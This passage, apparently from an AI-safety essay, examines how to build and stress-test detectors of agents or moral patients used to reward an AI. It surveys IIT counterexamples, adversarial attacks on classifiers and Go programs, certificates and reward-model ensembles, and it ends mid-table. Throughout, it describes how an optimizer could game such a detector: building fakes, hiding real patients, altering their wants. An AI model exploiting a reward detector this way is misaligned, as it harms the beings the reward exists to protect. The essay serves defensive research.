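*Agent foundations: not really math, not really science* compares the search for a definition of agency to the development of computer science, which began to make progress once people had a useful definition of computation that applied to machines of any material. In the 1930s, Alonzo Church, Alan Turing and others proposed definitions of computation that looked very different, and mathematicians proved that they all pick out the same functions. The precedent is encouraging, but agency so far lacks this agreement, because its definitions give conflicting answers about whether thermostats and paralysed people are agents.

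The two approaches may yet converge. Wentworth says that a concept often looks messy until somebody finds the right formulation, and that he once made the mistake of thinking biology was messy. But we can't tell from a list of successes how often such searches succeed, and nobody has found a robust formula for "furniture". A reader of the essay who works on collective decisions added that a search may succeed and still not find what people were looking for. Theorems such as Gibbard and Satterthwaite's rule out the simplest ideas of what a group wants, so a workable theory may have to describe something else. Similarly, an excellent theory of systems that steer the world could still rank the boxed chess program above the paralysed person.

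### Integrated information and the grid of logic gates

Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi introduced in 2004, tries to do for consciousness what Wentworth hopes to do for agency. It starts from properties that its supporters think every experience has, such as unity, and arrives at a measure, Φ (phi), of how much consciousness a physical system has. In *What is IIT?*, Pautz (2018) praises it as a simple and elegant theory that links consciousness to the physical world.

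Aaronson, in *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)* (2014), tested the theory with algebra. He used an early version of Φ, which one calculates as follows:

1. Describe the system as a list of $n$ variables and a rule that updates all of them at once.
2. Split the variables into two groups, $A$ and $B$. Give $A$ random values, leave $B$ as it is, apply the rule and measure how many bits of uncertainty this creates in $B$'s new values. Then do the same in the other direction and add the two numbers.
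3. Repeat this for every possible split. Find the split with the smallest total relative to the size of its smaller group. That split's total is Φ.

If the two halves of a system don't affect each other, Φ is zero. Another system might hold two whole numbers $x$ and $y$ from 0 to 6, and replace them with the remainders of $x + y$ and $x + 2y$ after division by 7. Randomizing either number makes the other's new value completely unpredictable, so each direction contributes $\log_2 7$, or about 2.8 bits, and Φ is about 5.6 bits.

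Aaronson did the same with $n$ numbers, using a table of multipliers called a Vandermonde matrix. It makes every group of new values depend as heavily as possible on the old values outside the group. All the splits then tie in the third step, which leaves Φ undefined. To break the tie, he replaced half the rows with copies of the other half. Intuitively this makes the system less integrated, but its Φ is now well defined and equals half the information the system can hold. With about $10^{14}$ numbers, which he thinks existing computers could handle, Φ would exceed any plausible value for a human brain. DVD players, which few people think are conscious, use closely related calculations to correct reading errors.

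Aaronson argues that simple logic gates with about three wires each can integrate information very well if they are connected in the right pattern, so a real machine wouldn't need the huge amount of wiring required to connect everything to everything else.

Tononi accepted the conclusion. In *Giulio Tononi and Me*, Aaronson quotes and answers his 14-page reply. Tononi went further and said that even a flat square grid of XOR gates, which output 1 when their two inputs differ, would be conscious. Its Φ grows roughly as the square root of the number of gates, so making the grid a hundred times larger makes Φ ten times larger. Tononi gave several reasons for trusting the theory over common sense:

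- Common sense has been wrong before, as when people thought that the Sun went round the Earth.
- The theory fits what neuroscientists know. The cerebellum has about 69 billion neurons but few connections between its modules, and removing it hardly affects consciousness. Removing the cerebral cortex, which has about 16 billion, ends it.
- Looking at a blank wall is a rich experience of positions and distances, and a grid has the structure to produce it.

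Aaronson answered that a definition must first agree with the clearest cases, just as a thermometer must be broken if it shows that boiling water is colder than ice. He also said that Tononi relies on common sense himself when he treats it as settled that the cerebellum isn't conscious, so he can't dismiss common sense about the grid. And if the experience of looking at a wall suggests that a grid is conscious, the experience of looking at a rope should suggest the same about a line of gates, even though its Φ is tiny. Aaronson seems to have the stronger argument, because nothing can show that a definition is wrong if no case is clear enough to count against it.

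Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026) offer a newer defence in *Integrated information theory*. They argue that a high Φ is not the same as a lot of consciousness. An inactive grid would have only a single, unchanging experience of empty space. They suggest also measuring how complex the contents of experience are and how much they vary over time. An inactive grid would score zero or very little on both. These measures make the grid less of a problem for the theory, but they wouldn't protect a detector for long, because an AI rewarded for variation would build a system that keeps changing. Aaronson's system can already keep changing by feeding its output back in as its next input, though nobody has calculated how complex its experience would be according to the theory.

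Aaronson's result is about consciousness and applies only partly to agency. Supporters can insist that the grid is conscious, since nobody can check. It would be harder to insist that it is an agent, because an experimenter can change the effects of its outputs and see whether it adapts. Definitions of agency therefore have the advantage of being easier to refute than definitions of consciousness.

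But the result shows how a plausible structural measure can fail. Φ works in familiar cases, because brains integrate a lot of information and rocks don't, but a simple machine can have a higher Φ than any brain. *The integrated information theory of consciousness* (2021) argues that Φ actually measures how effectively a network transfers information globally. Similarly, self-correction or competence may be common among agents without being what makes their interests matter. Aaronson found his example without a search, so a capable optimizer would presumably find one too.

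A structural measure can also make real patients easy to hide. *Of maps and grids* (Grasso, Haun and Tononi) compares two model networks that do the same things, including directing the gaze to a stimulus. Only one has sideways connections between its units, and according to the theory, only that one has the structure needed to experience space. If a detector relied on such a measure, an AI might rewire a digital mind so that the mind behaved as before but was no longer detected. Supporters of the theory would say that the experience had gone too, but if they were wrong, the detector would have missed a patient.

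### Whether a rock runs every program

Kosoy's approach and others like it look for agents among the programs that a physical system is running. This requires a rule for matching physical states to program states, and the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that under a careless rule, every physical system counts as running every program. Chalmers sets out and answers this argument in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996).

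A finite-state automaton is a very simple model of a computer, with a list of states and a rule for which state follows which. Even a rock can be matched to one that alternates between states A and B. Radiation and gravity keep disturbing the rock, so it is never in exactly the same total physical state twice, and its states can be labeled minute by minute without any state getting two labels. Suppose its states in the first, third, fifth and seventh minutes after 12:00 are labeled "A", and those in the second, fourth and sixth are labeled "B". From 12:00 to 12:07, the rock then goes through ABABABA, as the automaton would. With other labels, the same seven minutes match seven steps of any other automaton of this kind.

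A detector that allowed such labels would be useless as a reward. It could find Cora in the rock, happy under one set of labels and in agony under another. Her satisfaction would depend on which labels the detector used, and nothing the AI did to the rock would affect it.

Chalmers objects that the labels describe only what happened. A system that runs a program must also be such that it would have followed the program in circumstances that never arose, and the rock might have done something else if a cloud had passed over at 12:03. Kenton and colleagues use the same idea when they ask whether a system would adapt if its actions had different effects.

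Chalmers then finds that this condition is easier to satisfy than it looks. Suppose an object contains a clock, which reliably goes through a series of states, and a dial, which stays wherever somebody sets it. The dial could be a mark on a rock. For any automaton that receives no input, one can then label combinations of clock and dial states so that the object runs that automaton, including the parts of the program it never reaches.

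Adding inputs to the definition helps, but not enough. Suppose a machine outputs zero for every number it receives, and a program checks whether the number is prime, then outputs zero either way. If the machine also has a dial and records its inputs, it counts under the definition as running the program, even though it never checks whether a number is prime.

Chalmers's solution is to treat the program's state as a list of components. Each component must correspond to its own region of the physical system, and the regions must affect one another as the program specifies. Very few physical systems meet these requirements for a complicated program. The definition also sensibly includes people who are blind, deaf and paralysed, because their brains would respond in the right way if something stimulated the optic nerve or the visual cortex, even if nothing ever does.

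Two difficulties remain for a detector. Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, defends a weaker version of Putnam's claim, namely that over a limited period every open system goes through the same sequence of states as any given program. A detector that has only a recording of what happened therefore can't tell a mind from a rock whose states have been relabelled to match, so it has to run experiments or use a reliable model of what would have happened. Shagrir, in *Computation, implementation, cognition*, discusses a problem that also affects Chalmers's account: one physical system can run several automata at once. If two of them were agents with opposite wants, a detector would have to decide whether to count both.

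Chalmers's condition would apparently also count an encrypted mind, because each encrypted component has its own place in the computer's memory and corresponds to one component of the mind. Limiting the detector to simple matchings would exclude the rock, but also the encrypted mind.

### Maximizing a classifier that resists small changes

Classifiers don't all fail in the same way under optimization. Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, compared ordinary image classifiers with adversarially trained ones. Adversarial training repeats three steps:

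1. Take a labelled photograph.
2. Search for a small change to its pixels that makes the classifier do as badly as possible.
3. Train the classifier to give the right label anyway.

Altering an image to raise an ordinary classifier's score for "dog" produces something that looks like noise. The same procedure with an adversarially trained classifier produces something that people recognize as a dog, even when the changes to the pixels are much larger than any made during training.

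The experiment suggests that a learned detector need not reward meaningless patterns. After adversarial training, small changes that people would ignore can't affect the score much, so the search has to change features that people also use. An adversarially trained agency detector might likewise push an optimizer towards things that at least resemble agents.

However, the result is only a picture of a dog. Similarly, an AI that maximized an equally robust agency detector might produce lifelike puppets or films of contented people, which would be more convincing than molecular smiley faces but no better for anyone. The search also stayed within a set distance of its starting image, so the experiment doesn't show what an unlimited search would find.

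The *SPOOF* experiments showed that newer classifiers still have the problem. How engineers train a classifier seems to matter more than how recent it is.

### Proofs, computing costs and the discovery of errors

People can prove more about structural definitions than about learned classifiers. Kenton and colleagues have a proof for their algorithm, and nobody has a comparable theorem for a classifier trained on photographs of animals. For some classifiers, engineers can prove that the answer won't change as long as no pixel changes by more than a tiny amount, but an optimizer can make much larger changes. Still, a theorem about a definition shows only that a procedure finds whatever satisfies the definition, and mathematics can't settle whether the definition picks out the beings that matter.

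Classifiers are faster. A trained network can judge an image in a fraction of a second, whereas calculating Φ for just 100 variables means comparing about $10^{30}$ splits. Aaronson conjectures that even approximating Φ is NP-hard. If he is right, and if P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe, then no method can approximate Φ quickly for every large system. The current version of the theory also requires trying every way of dividing the matter into parts, every time step and every way of describing the parts' states. Barrett and colleagues say that nobody has investigated how to do this.

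They also argue that Φ is not well defined for real physical systems. The formula requires the probability of each next state given only the present one. Under the descriptions neuroscientists normally use, a brain's next state also depends on earlier ones, so the formula gives no value for Φ. Researchers have calculated Φ only for toy systems of a few on–off units. Not all definitions of agency have this flaw, but a detector would have to apply them to the same brains, and do so quickly if an AI were choosing among a billion plans.

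So in practice, designers would have to replace the definition with something easier to calculate. Whether its guarantees still hold depends on whether the replacement is what Barrett and colleagues call an approximation or a proxy. Newton's theory approximates Einstein's for the path of a rocket, because physicists can calculate the largest possible error. A country's economic output is a proxy for its standard of living, because no formula connects the two. Wentworth's limit of $2\varepsilon$ holds for an approximation with a known maximum error, but a proxy has no such limit.

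Everything that researchers have measured in real brains is a proxy for Φ in this sense. The most successful is the perturbational complexity index, which measures how varied the brain's electrical response to a magnetic pulse is. It is reliably lower in deep sleep and under anaesthesia than in waking rest, and doctors have used it to assess patients with brain injuries. It would be a good instrument for the biologist with the census. But when researchers tried several proxies for Φ on simple simulated systems, the same change often raised some and lowered others. An optimizer's results could therefore depend heavily on which proxy its designers had picked.

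Errors in definitions and classifiers are also found in different ways. Anyone can read a definition and look for a counterexample, and one counterexample can expose a whole family of fakes. Aaronson gave one in a blog post, though ten years after Tononi's theory was first published. Finding a classifier's errors usually requires a search like Nguyen and colleagues', which turns up fooling images without showing how many more there are. But people can look at a fooling image and agree that it isn't a starfish, whereas when a definition gives a strange answer, its supporters may call the answer a discovery, as Tononi did, and leave the definition unchanged.

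An exact definition would offer little protection for a detector built today, because no existing definition is both suitable and computable for a human being. Definitions have better long-term prospects than classifiers, because a classifier can't satisfy Wentworth's condition unless somebody first states exactly what it should be close to.

### Combining a definition with a learned model

The most obvious compromise is to train a network to estimate the answer a definition would give. Engineers calculate the exact answer for many small systems and use those answers as labels, so they never run out of correct labels. They can also check any suspicious result if the system is small enough, but people and cities are far too large. The AI is rewarded for the network's estimate, not the exact answer. Even if the network is within 0.01 of the exact answer on every test, the AI will look for an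 untested arrangement on which the network is wrong by 100. This detector therefore has all the weaknesses of a learned classifier, in addition to any flaw in the definition.

A learned model could instead suggest where an agent might be and which variables describe it, which definitions leave to people. A computer would then apply the definition exactly. A bad suggestion wouldn't create a fake agent as long as this check rejected it. The check would also have to cover the choice of variables, or the model could describe a rock in a way that makes it pass. If the model never suggested Cora, nobody would check whether she was an agent. An AI scored on the average would then have a reason to make her look like something the model wouldn't suggest.

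Designers could also require an entity to pass both the structural definition and the learned classifier. A sculpture of a smiling person might fool the classifier, but it would fail the definition because it wouldn't adapt when its actions had different effects. The fast switch might satisfy the definition, but it looks nothing like the agents in the classifier's training data. To pass both tests, the AI would need to build something like a lifelike puppet with a few lines of code that steer it towards a goal. This would take more resources than the sculpture or the switch, but probably far fewer than a person. However, a classifier trained on moving animals might reject a paralysed person, and so might a definition applied only to the movements of their limbs. Requiring both tests would therefore let fewer fakes through but miss more paralysed people.

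## Testing a detector with an adversarial optimizer before use

Before designers use any kind of detector to reward a powerful AI, they will want to know how easily an optimizer can exploit the detector. They could stress-test it by having a second optimizer attack it in a small simulated world. They would reward this attacker for building fake patients, making the detector miss real ones, or changing patients' wants to ones that take fewer resources to satisfy. Because the designers wrote the simulation, they know what it contains and can tell when an attack has worked.

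Nobody seems to have published such a test for an agency detector. The closest precedent is probably *Discovering Sensorimotor Agency in Cellular Automata using Diversity Search* (2024), which describes a search for agent-like patterns in a cellular automaton. Statistics calculated after 2,000 time steps determine whether a pattern counts as an agent. The researchers measured a pattern's robustness as the share of 50 runs, each with different obstacles, in which it still passed. They were looking for real agents, and to look for patterns that passed without being agents, they would have needed a second way of telling whether a pattern was an agent.

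### An illustrative design

The following design is an illustration with invented numbers. The world is a 20-by-20 grid. It contains creatures, each with a favourite colour of food and a program that plans a route to that food. If the floor starts to carry a creature sideways, its program plans a new route. The designers stipulate that these creatures are the only patients. The world also contains walls, blocks, conveyor belts and clockwork toys that repeat a fixed list of moves. The detector can watch the grid and run experiments on it, but cannot read the programs.

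The attacker can place and move objects, pen creatures in, freeze them, or train them to like another colour. Each action uses part of a budget of 100 units, and the attacker may take a million readings from the detector. It has three tasks:

- **Fakes.** It earns a reward when the detector gives a positive score to an arrangement that contains no creature.
- **Missed patients.** It earns a reward when the detector stops registering a creature that is still there and still wants the same food.
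- **Changed wants.** The detector makes no mistake in this case, so the designers have to check the score instead. The attacker earns a reward when the score rises although the creatures get no more of what they originally wanted.

The main measure is the fewest resources a successful fake needs per point of score. Suppose that feeding a creature takes 40 units of resources and adds 1 point. If the best fake takes 8 units and scores 0.5, fakes take only 16 units per point, so an AI rewarded with this score would build them. If a repair means that the best fake takes 30 units for the same score, fakes take 60 units per point and the AI would do better to feed the creatures. For missed patients, the designers compare the resources needed to hide a creature with those needed to help it. They should also record how many readings the attacker needed, because this indicates how much searching the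 detector can withstand.

A detector could make fakes very hard to produce by rejecting nearly everything, including the creatures. The designers therefore need to hold the share of creatures it misses at a fixed, low level while they compare how hard fakes are to produce. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) similarly recommends comparing detectors of prompt injection (hidden instructions in the text that an AI system reads) at the same low rate of false alarms.

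Designers will want to train the detector on the fakes that attackers find, so they have to hold some attackers back for the final test. These should use different search methods from the others, since a detector may learn to recognize the fakes that one method produces. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) describes a related problem with a tool that finds unauthorized AI agents on company computers. One version missed every test agent whose provider used a shared delivery network. The paper reports a fix, but acknowledges that those agents could no longer show how the tool would do on cases nobody had looked at. It also says the test agents were easy to see because the researchers had built them themselves. The creatures in the grid might be too easy to detect for the same reason.

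Structural definitions are easier to test this way than learned classifiers. A computer can apply the same definition to a grid and to a brain if someone supplies the variables. A classifier trained on videos of animals can't take a grid as input, so designers would have to train a new one, and testing the new one would reveal little about the original.

### What a clean result shows

Suppose the held-back attacker makes 3,000 independent attempts and every one fails. If its true chance of success were $p$ per attempt, the chance of this clean result would be

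$$(1 - p)^{3000}.$$

For $p = 0.001$, this is 0.0497. If the success rate were 0.1% or more, a clean result would occur less than 5% of the time, so the designers can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%. In general, $n$ clean attempts give a bound of about $3/n$, so a bound of one in a million requires about three million attempts.

The bound applies only to this attacker, budget and world. An attacker with a better method might succeed every time. Even against the same attacker, a rate below 0.1% may not be low enough. If the true rate is 0.05%, the detector has a 22% chance of passing the test, and an attacker that then makes 10,000 attempts will succeed about five times.

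Repeating the test after each repair also weakens the result. A detector with a failure rate of exactly 0.1% passes 5% of the time. If designers test twenty such versions, they have a 64% chance of finding at least one that passes, and they would deploy it although it is no better than the others. They therefore need to decide in advance how many versions they will test, or use a new attacker and a stricter standard for the last version.

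### What happened to other systems under attack

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, tried to make a classifier that almost never fails to reject story continuations in which somebody gets hurt. After ordinary training, they trained it in three rounds on examples that had fooled it. Contractors wrote the first set by hand, and a language model paraphrased these to make the second. For the third, contractors used a tool that highlighted the words that most influenced the classifier and suggested replacements.

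Before this extra training, contractors needed 20 minutes on average to find an example that fooled the classifier, or 13 with the tool. Afterwards they needed 44 minutes, or 26 with the tool. The final classifier also missed fewer of the examples written to fool earlier versions. But on an ordinary test, the original and final classifiers each missed 2 of 2,447 injuries, and finding that many injuries had taken about 100,000 labelled examples. This is good evidence for measuring how much effort a successful attack takes, as well as the failure rate on ordinary cases.

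The classifier achieved its low failure rate through very conservative filtering, which also rejected about a quarter of harmless continuations. This did little damage because the program could write another continuation. An agency detector that kept out fakes by rejecting a quarter of real patients would do far more damage, since one patient can't replace another.

The result also depended on who was attacking. The contractors tended to submit borderline cases, especially against the later classifiers. The researchers used the same tool and got more blatant injuries past the classifier, partly because they tried different tricks.

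Attacks designed for a particular defence can be much more effective than general ones. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) examined thirteen defences meant to protect classifiers, mostly image classifiers, against small, misleading changes to their input. All had appeared at leading conferences, and nearly all had withstood their inventors' own attempts at tailored attacks. Tramèr and colleagues broke every one, usually with simpler attacks than the inventors had tried. In the following two examples, their attacks could change each colour value by at most about 3% of its range.

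One defence made the classifier's output jump unpredictably in response to tiny changes in the image. Attackers usually calculate which small change will increase the classifier's error most, and the jumps made this calculation useless. The inventors reported 50.0% accuracy under attack. Tramèr and colleagues found the overall trend by averaging over 20,000 random variations of the image, and accuracy fell to 0.16% because the defence had only made one kind of search harder.

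Another defence added random noise to each image and rejected the image as tampered with if the classifier's scores changed suspiciously. Its inventors reported that it caught 71.4% of altered images. Tramèr and colleagues altered images until the classifier's scores resembled its scores for an ordinary picture of something else. This cut the detection rate to 17%, and a version of the attack that also accounted for the noise cut it to zero. An agency detector that rejects suspiciously blissful fakes could fail in the same way if an optimizer built fakes with the readings of a moderately contented person.

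A third classifier used so much randomness that it sometimes mislabelled even unaltered pictures, so an attacker could succeed by submitting the same picture until the classifier mislabelled it. An AI could exploit a noisy agency detector in the same way if it chose when to take the reading that counted.

Tramèr and colleagues conclude that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because each defence needs an attack designed for it. A stress test would therefore need both a search algorithm and people who study the detector and design attacks by hand.

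### Attempts to repair Go programs

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an attacker that learned to beat KataGo, a leading program for the board game Go. The attacker gets KataGo to form a ring of stones, which KataGo wrongly evaluates as safe, and then captures the ring. It won 97% of its games against a 2022 version of KataGo, although it otherwise plays so badly that amateurs can beat it. One of the researchers learned to use the same attack without a computer's help. The attack worked even though Go should favour a defender, since the best programs play far better than any human, an opponent has only a limited set of legal moves, and the winner is clear.

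Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three repairs:

1. KataGo's developers had added positions with such rings to its training games.
2. Tseng and colleagues alternately trained an attacker against the program and the program against the attacker, for nine rounds.
3. They built a new Go program around a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network, in case the old kind was to blame.

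The first two repairs worked well against the attackers that the programs had trained against. The original attacker never won against the first repaired program. But new attackers beat all three:

| Repair | Attacker | Search steps per move by the program | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added positions, December 2023 version | New trick without a ring | 512 | 91% |
| Added positions, December 2023 version | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
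| Added positions, May 2024 version | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds | Separately trained ring attack | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds | Separately trained ring attack | 4,096 | 4% |
| Different network | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

These attackers often took little compute to train. The one with the new trick used 6% of the compute that had gone into the program it beat. The two that attacked the nine-round program used 26% and less than 5%.

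The repairs did make attacks harder. The separately trained attacker nearly always lost once the program searched 4,096 steps before each move, and training the attacker further didn't help. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any fixed attack takes much less computing than finding it. In their nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them, so training on a large enough variety of attacks might eventually work.

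A comment by KataGo's developer, in a discussion of a post about the same experiments called *Beyond the Board*, helps explain the failures. Rings can differ in size, in what they enclose and in other ways, so the number of combinations is enormous. Rings are rare when a program plays against itself, so it never learns to handle most of them. An attacker that finds one or two of the resulting flaws can exploit them and has little reason to look for more. Fixing the flaw that a stress test finds may therefore leave many others, and testing the repaired detector against the same attacker won't reveal them.

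### Robustness in 2025 and 2026

These experiments are several years old, and it is unclear whether anyone has since made a Go program that withstands newly trained attackers. For AI systems in general, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that even the best models remain vulnerable to the best attacks, though developers have greatly increased the effort needed to break their safeguards. It describes training on attacks as the standard but flawed defence.

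Image classifiers show a similar mix of progress and failure. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) examined 186 classifiers trained to resist attack, from a catalogue that runs to 2024. In the main test, on small colour pictures in ten categories, the most robust classifier correctly labels 93.6% of unaltered pictures and 75.28% of pictures under attack, again with changes of at most about 3%. The best ordinary classifier correctly labels 99.5% of unaltered pictures. If agency detectors involved a similar trade-off, making one harder to fool would also make it worse at recognizing existing patients.

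A detector that resists one kind of attack may also still be vulnerable to others. *Auto-ART* (2026) summarizes a comparison of 16 models against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths, in which worst-case accuracy was below random guessing. An optimizer that can rearrange matter can use many more kinds of attack than these nine.

The best prompt-injection detectors in *Passing the Test You Trained On* caught more than 70% of injections in each of two tests and almost never flagged harmless text. But the paper warns that every detection rate it reports would be lower against an attacker who knew the detector. An AI rewarded by an agency detector would be in a similar position to that attacker, because it would learn a great deal about the detector.

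### When the deployed AI searches better than the testers

A stress test reveals the easiest fake that the testers' attacker could find. A more capable AI may find an easier one, and designers want a detector because they expect to deploy an AI that is very good at searching. I think this rules out treating a clean result as proof of safety, but testers can make the test more informative in several ways.

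The designers can start by giving the attacker advantages that the deployed AI won't have. They can show it the detector's inner workings, give it attacks designed by hand, and let it build everything with a tenth of the resources normally required. If it still can't produce a fake that beats honest help, the deployed AI would have to find one that needs less than a tenth of the resources of any the attacker found. The Go results suggest that an attacker can find serious flaws without being as capable as the system it attacks. But the flaws a weak attacker can find are the easiest for a powerful AI to find, so the designers learn little about the ones that remain.

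Designers can also measure how the resources needed for the most efficient fake fall as the attacker searches more. Suppose they fall from 320 units per point to 240 and then to 180 as the number of readings rises tenfold each time. If the trend continued, after six more tenfold increases a fake would need fewer resources than feeding a creature, which takes 40 units per point. The designers could then try to keep the AI's search well below that level. However, an attacker may discover a new kind of trick, like the one that beat KataGo without a ring, and the resources needed would then drop suddenly.

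### Certificates

A certificate is a proof that no attack of a certain kind can succeed, however clever the attacker. One common method for images, randomized smoothing, adds random noise to many copies of a picture and takes the classifier's most common answer. If there are two possible answers, and at least a share $p$ of all noisy copies would get the more common one, no change smaller than

$$r = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

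can alter the result. Here $\sigma$ is the strength of the noise, and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, which is 2.33 for 99%. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixels, each of which runs from 0 (black) to 1 (white). With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.99$, $r$ is about 1.16. This covers turning one black pixel white, a change of size 1, but not two, a change of size 1.41.

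*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) notes that such guarantees take a lot of computing and typically cover only some of the changes too small for people to notice. They also don't show that the classifier's answer is right. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) describes an attack that changes a picture by more than its certificate covers, but too little for people to notice. The classifier gives the altered picture a wrong label and a new certificate, because it gives the closest pictures the same wrong label.

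A certificate of this kind offers little assurance against an optimizer that rearranges matter, because the optimizer doesn't have to stay close to anything the designers have checked. It can build a fake from scratch, and the fake may have a valid certificate. The number of pixels that change also has little to do with how hard the change is to make or whether it matters. If Cora walks across a room, she remains the same patient, yet far more pixels may change than if the AI replaces her with a lifelike puppet in the same position.

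A more useful certificate would limit resources instead of pixels, guaranteeing that nothing the AI could build with less than a given amount of resources would score above a given level unless it contained a real patient. In the grid, a computer could establish this for very small amounts by checking every possibility. There are about 84 billion ways to place up to five identical blocks on 400 squares, and checking a million a second would take about a day. With exactly ten blocks, it would take about 800,000 years. For larger amounts, and certainly for the physical world, designers would need a mathematical argument that covers many arrangements at once.

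### Proving properties of the detector

Structural definitions sometimes make it possible to rule out a class of false positives by argument. Kenton and colleagues' definition excludes anything that never adapts. If the detector applies it exactly, no clockwork toy with a fixed list of moves can count as an agent, however many such toys an optimizer tries. Unlike the evidence from a stress test, this guarantee doesn't weaken when the optimizer is stronger.

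The proof still depends on the detector having an accurate description of the object and on its experiments working as intended. It also doesn't stop the optimizer from adding a sensor to the clockwork toy and a short rule that changes its route when the floor starts to carry it sideways. If the toy then responds in the right way to the detector's experiments, it may satisfy the definition as a trivial agent. Designers could use a stress test to find out how few units it takes to build such a toy, and whether that is fewer than it takes to feed a creature.

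## Pessimism, ensembles and limited optimization

Even a carefully tested detector will make some errors, but designers can limit how much an optimizer gains from them. They can be pessimistic and reward only improvements that every plausible detector confirms. They can also combine several detectors, or limit how hard the AI searches for a high score.

### Pessimism in two directions

Suppose the designers have three detectors and can't tell which is right. All three accept Ann, who is at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Detectors A and B also accept an octopus, which is at 0.8, but C doesn't. Only A accepts a small electronic device that the AI could build. The simplest kind of pessimism judges each plan by the lowest of the three totals:

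| Plan | A | B | C | Lowest total | Worst change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1.3 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Build the device, fully satisfied | 2.3 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Raise Ann to 0.7 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 0.7 | +0.2 |
| Starve the octopus and raise Ann to 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | **0.8** | −0.5 |

This rule gives the AI no reason to build the device, but it makes the AI starve the octopus, because the lowest total usually comes from the strictest detector, which doesn't count the octopus as an agent.

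Pessimism therefore has to be strict about new entities that would earn a reward and inclusive about existing beings that the AI might harm. Comparing each plan with doing nothing, one detector at a time, achieves both:

$$\text{value of a plan} = \min_k \big[ S_k(\text{plan}) - S_k(\text{nothing}) \big],$$

where $S_k$ is the total according to detector $k$. The device earns nothing unless all the detectors accept it, and harm to the octopus counts in full if even one detector accepts the octopus. The last column of the table shows that the AI would now simply help Ann.

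The same rule can also cover uncertainty about what people want. If the designers can't tell whether Dan wants to win or lose at chess, any change to his results is bad under one of the two possibilities, so the AI doesn't interfere with his chess.

The main danger is paralysis. If one plausible detector counts insects as agents and another counts thermostats, almost anything the AI does will harm something that a detector counts as an agent. Carroll and colleagues found a similar problem when they gave every possible version of a person a veto. The rule also treats doing nothing as blameless, even if Cora is starving.

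Designers could reduce the paralysis by setting two thresholds for the detector's estimate of the probability that something is a patient. The AI might be rewarded for a new entity's happiness only if that probability is above 99%, but penalized for any entity's suffering if it is above 5%. If the AI built digital workers that had a 50% probability of being patients, it would then gain nothing from their happiness and lose reward if they suffered. With the 99% threshold alone, it could mistreat them without penalty.

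An octopus with a 50% probability of being an agent is a harder case, because under this rule the AI may not harm it but has no reason to help it. The 99% threshold for helping exists because an AI can mass-produce fake agents, but octopuses that were alive before the AI started can't be its fakes. Designers could therefore use the 5% threshold for both helping and harming every being on a list fixed in advance, and keep the 99% threshold for helping newcomers.

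These thresholds work only if the probabilities stay accurate under optimization. The strict threshold may also have a serious drawback. If contented digital minds are moral patients but no detector is 99% sure of it, the AI has no reason to create them, which could be a catastrophe on the total view.

### Several detectors and their shared mistakes

Suppose each of five detectors wrongly accepts 1% of fakes. If their mistakes are independent, all five accept the same fake with probability

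$$0.01^5 = 10^{-10},$$

or once in ten billion cases. An optimizer that tried ten million fakes would have about a 0.1% chance of finding one. But suppose the five detectors share a blind spot that covers 0.1% of fakes. All five then accept about one fake in a thousand, and the optimizer finds about 10,000. Adding another 95 detectors with the same blind spot would change nothing.

Designers can also use an ensemble to protect anything that at least one detector accepts. If each of five detectors independently accepts 1% of rocks, the ensemble protects 4.9% of them. Shared blind spots limit this approach too, because a patient whom all five detectors miss gets no protection.

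*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) tested ensembles of reward models, the learned scores that developers use to train language models. The researchers used a large reward model as a stand-in for human judgement and trained five smaller ones to imitate it. The five learned from the same data and differed only in their random seeds, which set the order of the data and the starting values of some of their parameters. In some runs, the researchers made a quarter of the labels wrong, because people often disagree about which of two answers is better.

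They combined the five scores by taking the average, by taking the lowest, or by subtracting a penalty for disagreement from the average:

$$\bar R - \lambda \,\mathrm{Var}(R).$$

Suppose four models give a bad answer 0.2 and the fifth gives it 4.2. Its average is 1.0, which is higher than the average for a good answer that all five rate at 0.9. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the penalty lowers the bad answer's score to −0.28. Taking the lowest of the five scores instead lowers it to 0.2. Both pessimistic rules therefore choose the good answer.

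Coste and colleagues then used each rule to pick the best of up to 12,500 answers to a question. Picking from more answers never reduced true quality under either pessimistic rule, but it did under the average when the labels were noisy. The ensembles improved final quality over a single reward model by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones.

Ensembles were less effective when the researchers trained a language model on the score. The pessimistic rules reduced the damage from too much optimization, but preventing it completely also required a small penalty on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model departs from its original behaviour. With a single reward model, preventing the damage required a penalty twenty times as large, which significantly reduced quality.

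Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues reached a less hopeful conclusion in *Helping or Herding?* (2023). They trained five language models from scratch, each with a different random seed and sample of text, then made five reward models from each. This let them compare ensembles whose members came from different language models with ensembles whose members came from the same one.

All 25 reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary test data, but they disagreed about unusual answers. When two with separate origins each picked the best of 16 answers, they made different choices more than half the time. On a task of summarizing forum posts, the researchers measured how often an answer picked by the largest models beat the original model's answer, according to a still larger reward model:

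| Reward | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Single reward model | 85.3% |
| Five with a common origin | 87.3% |
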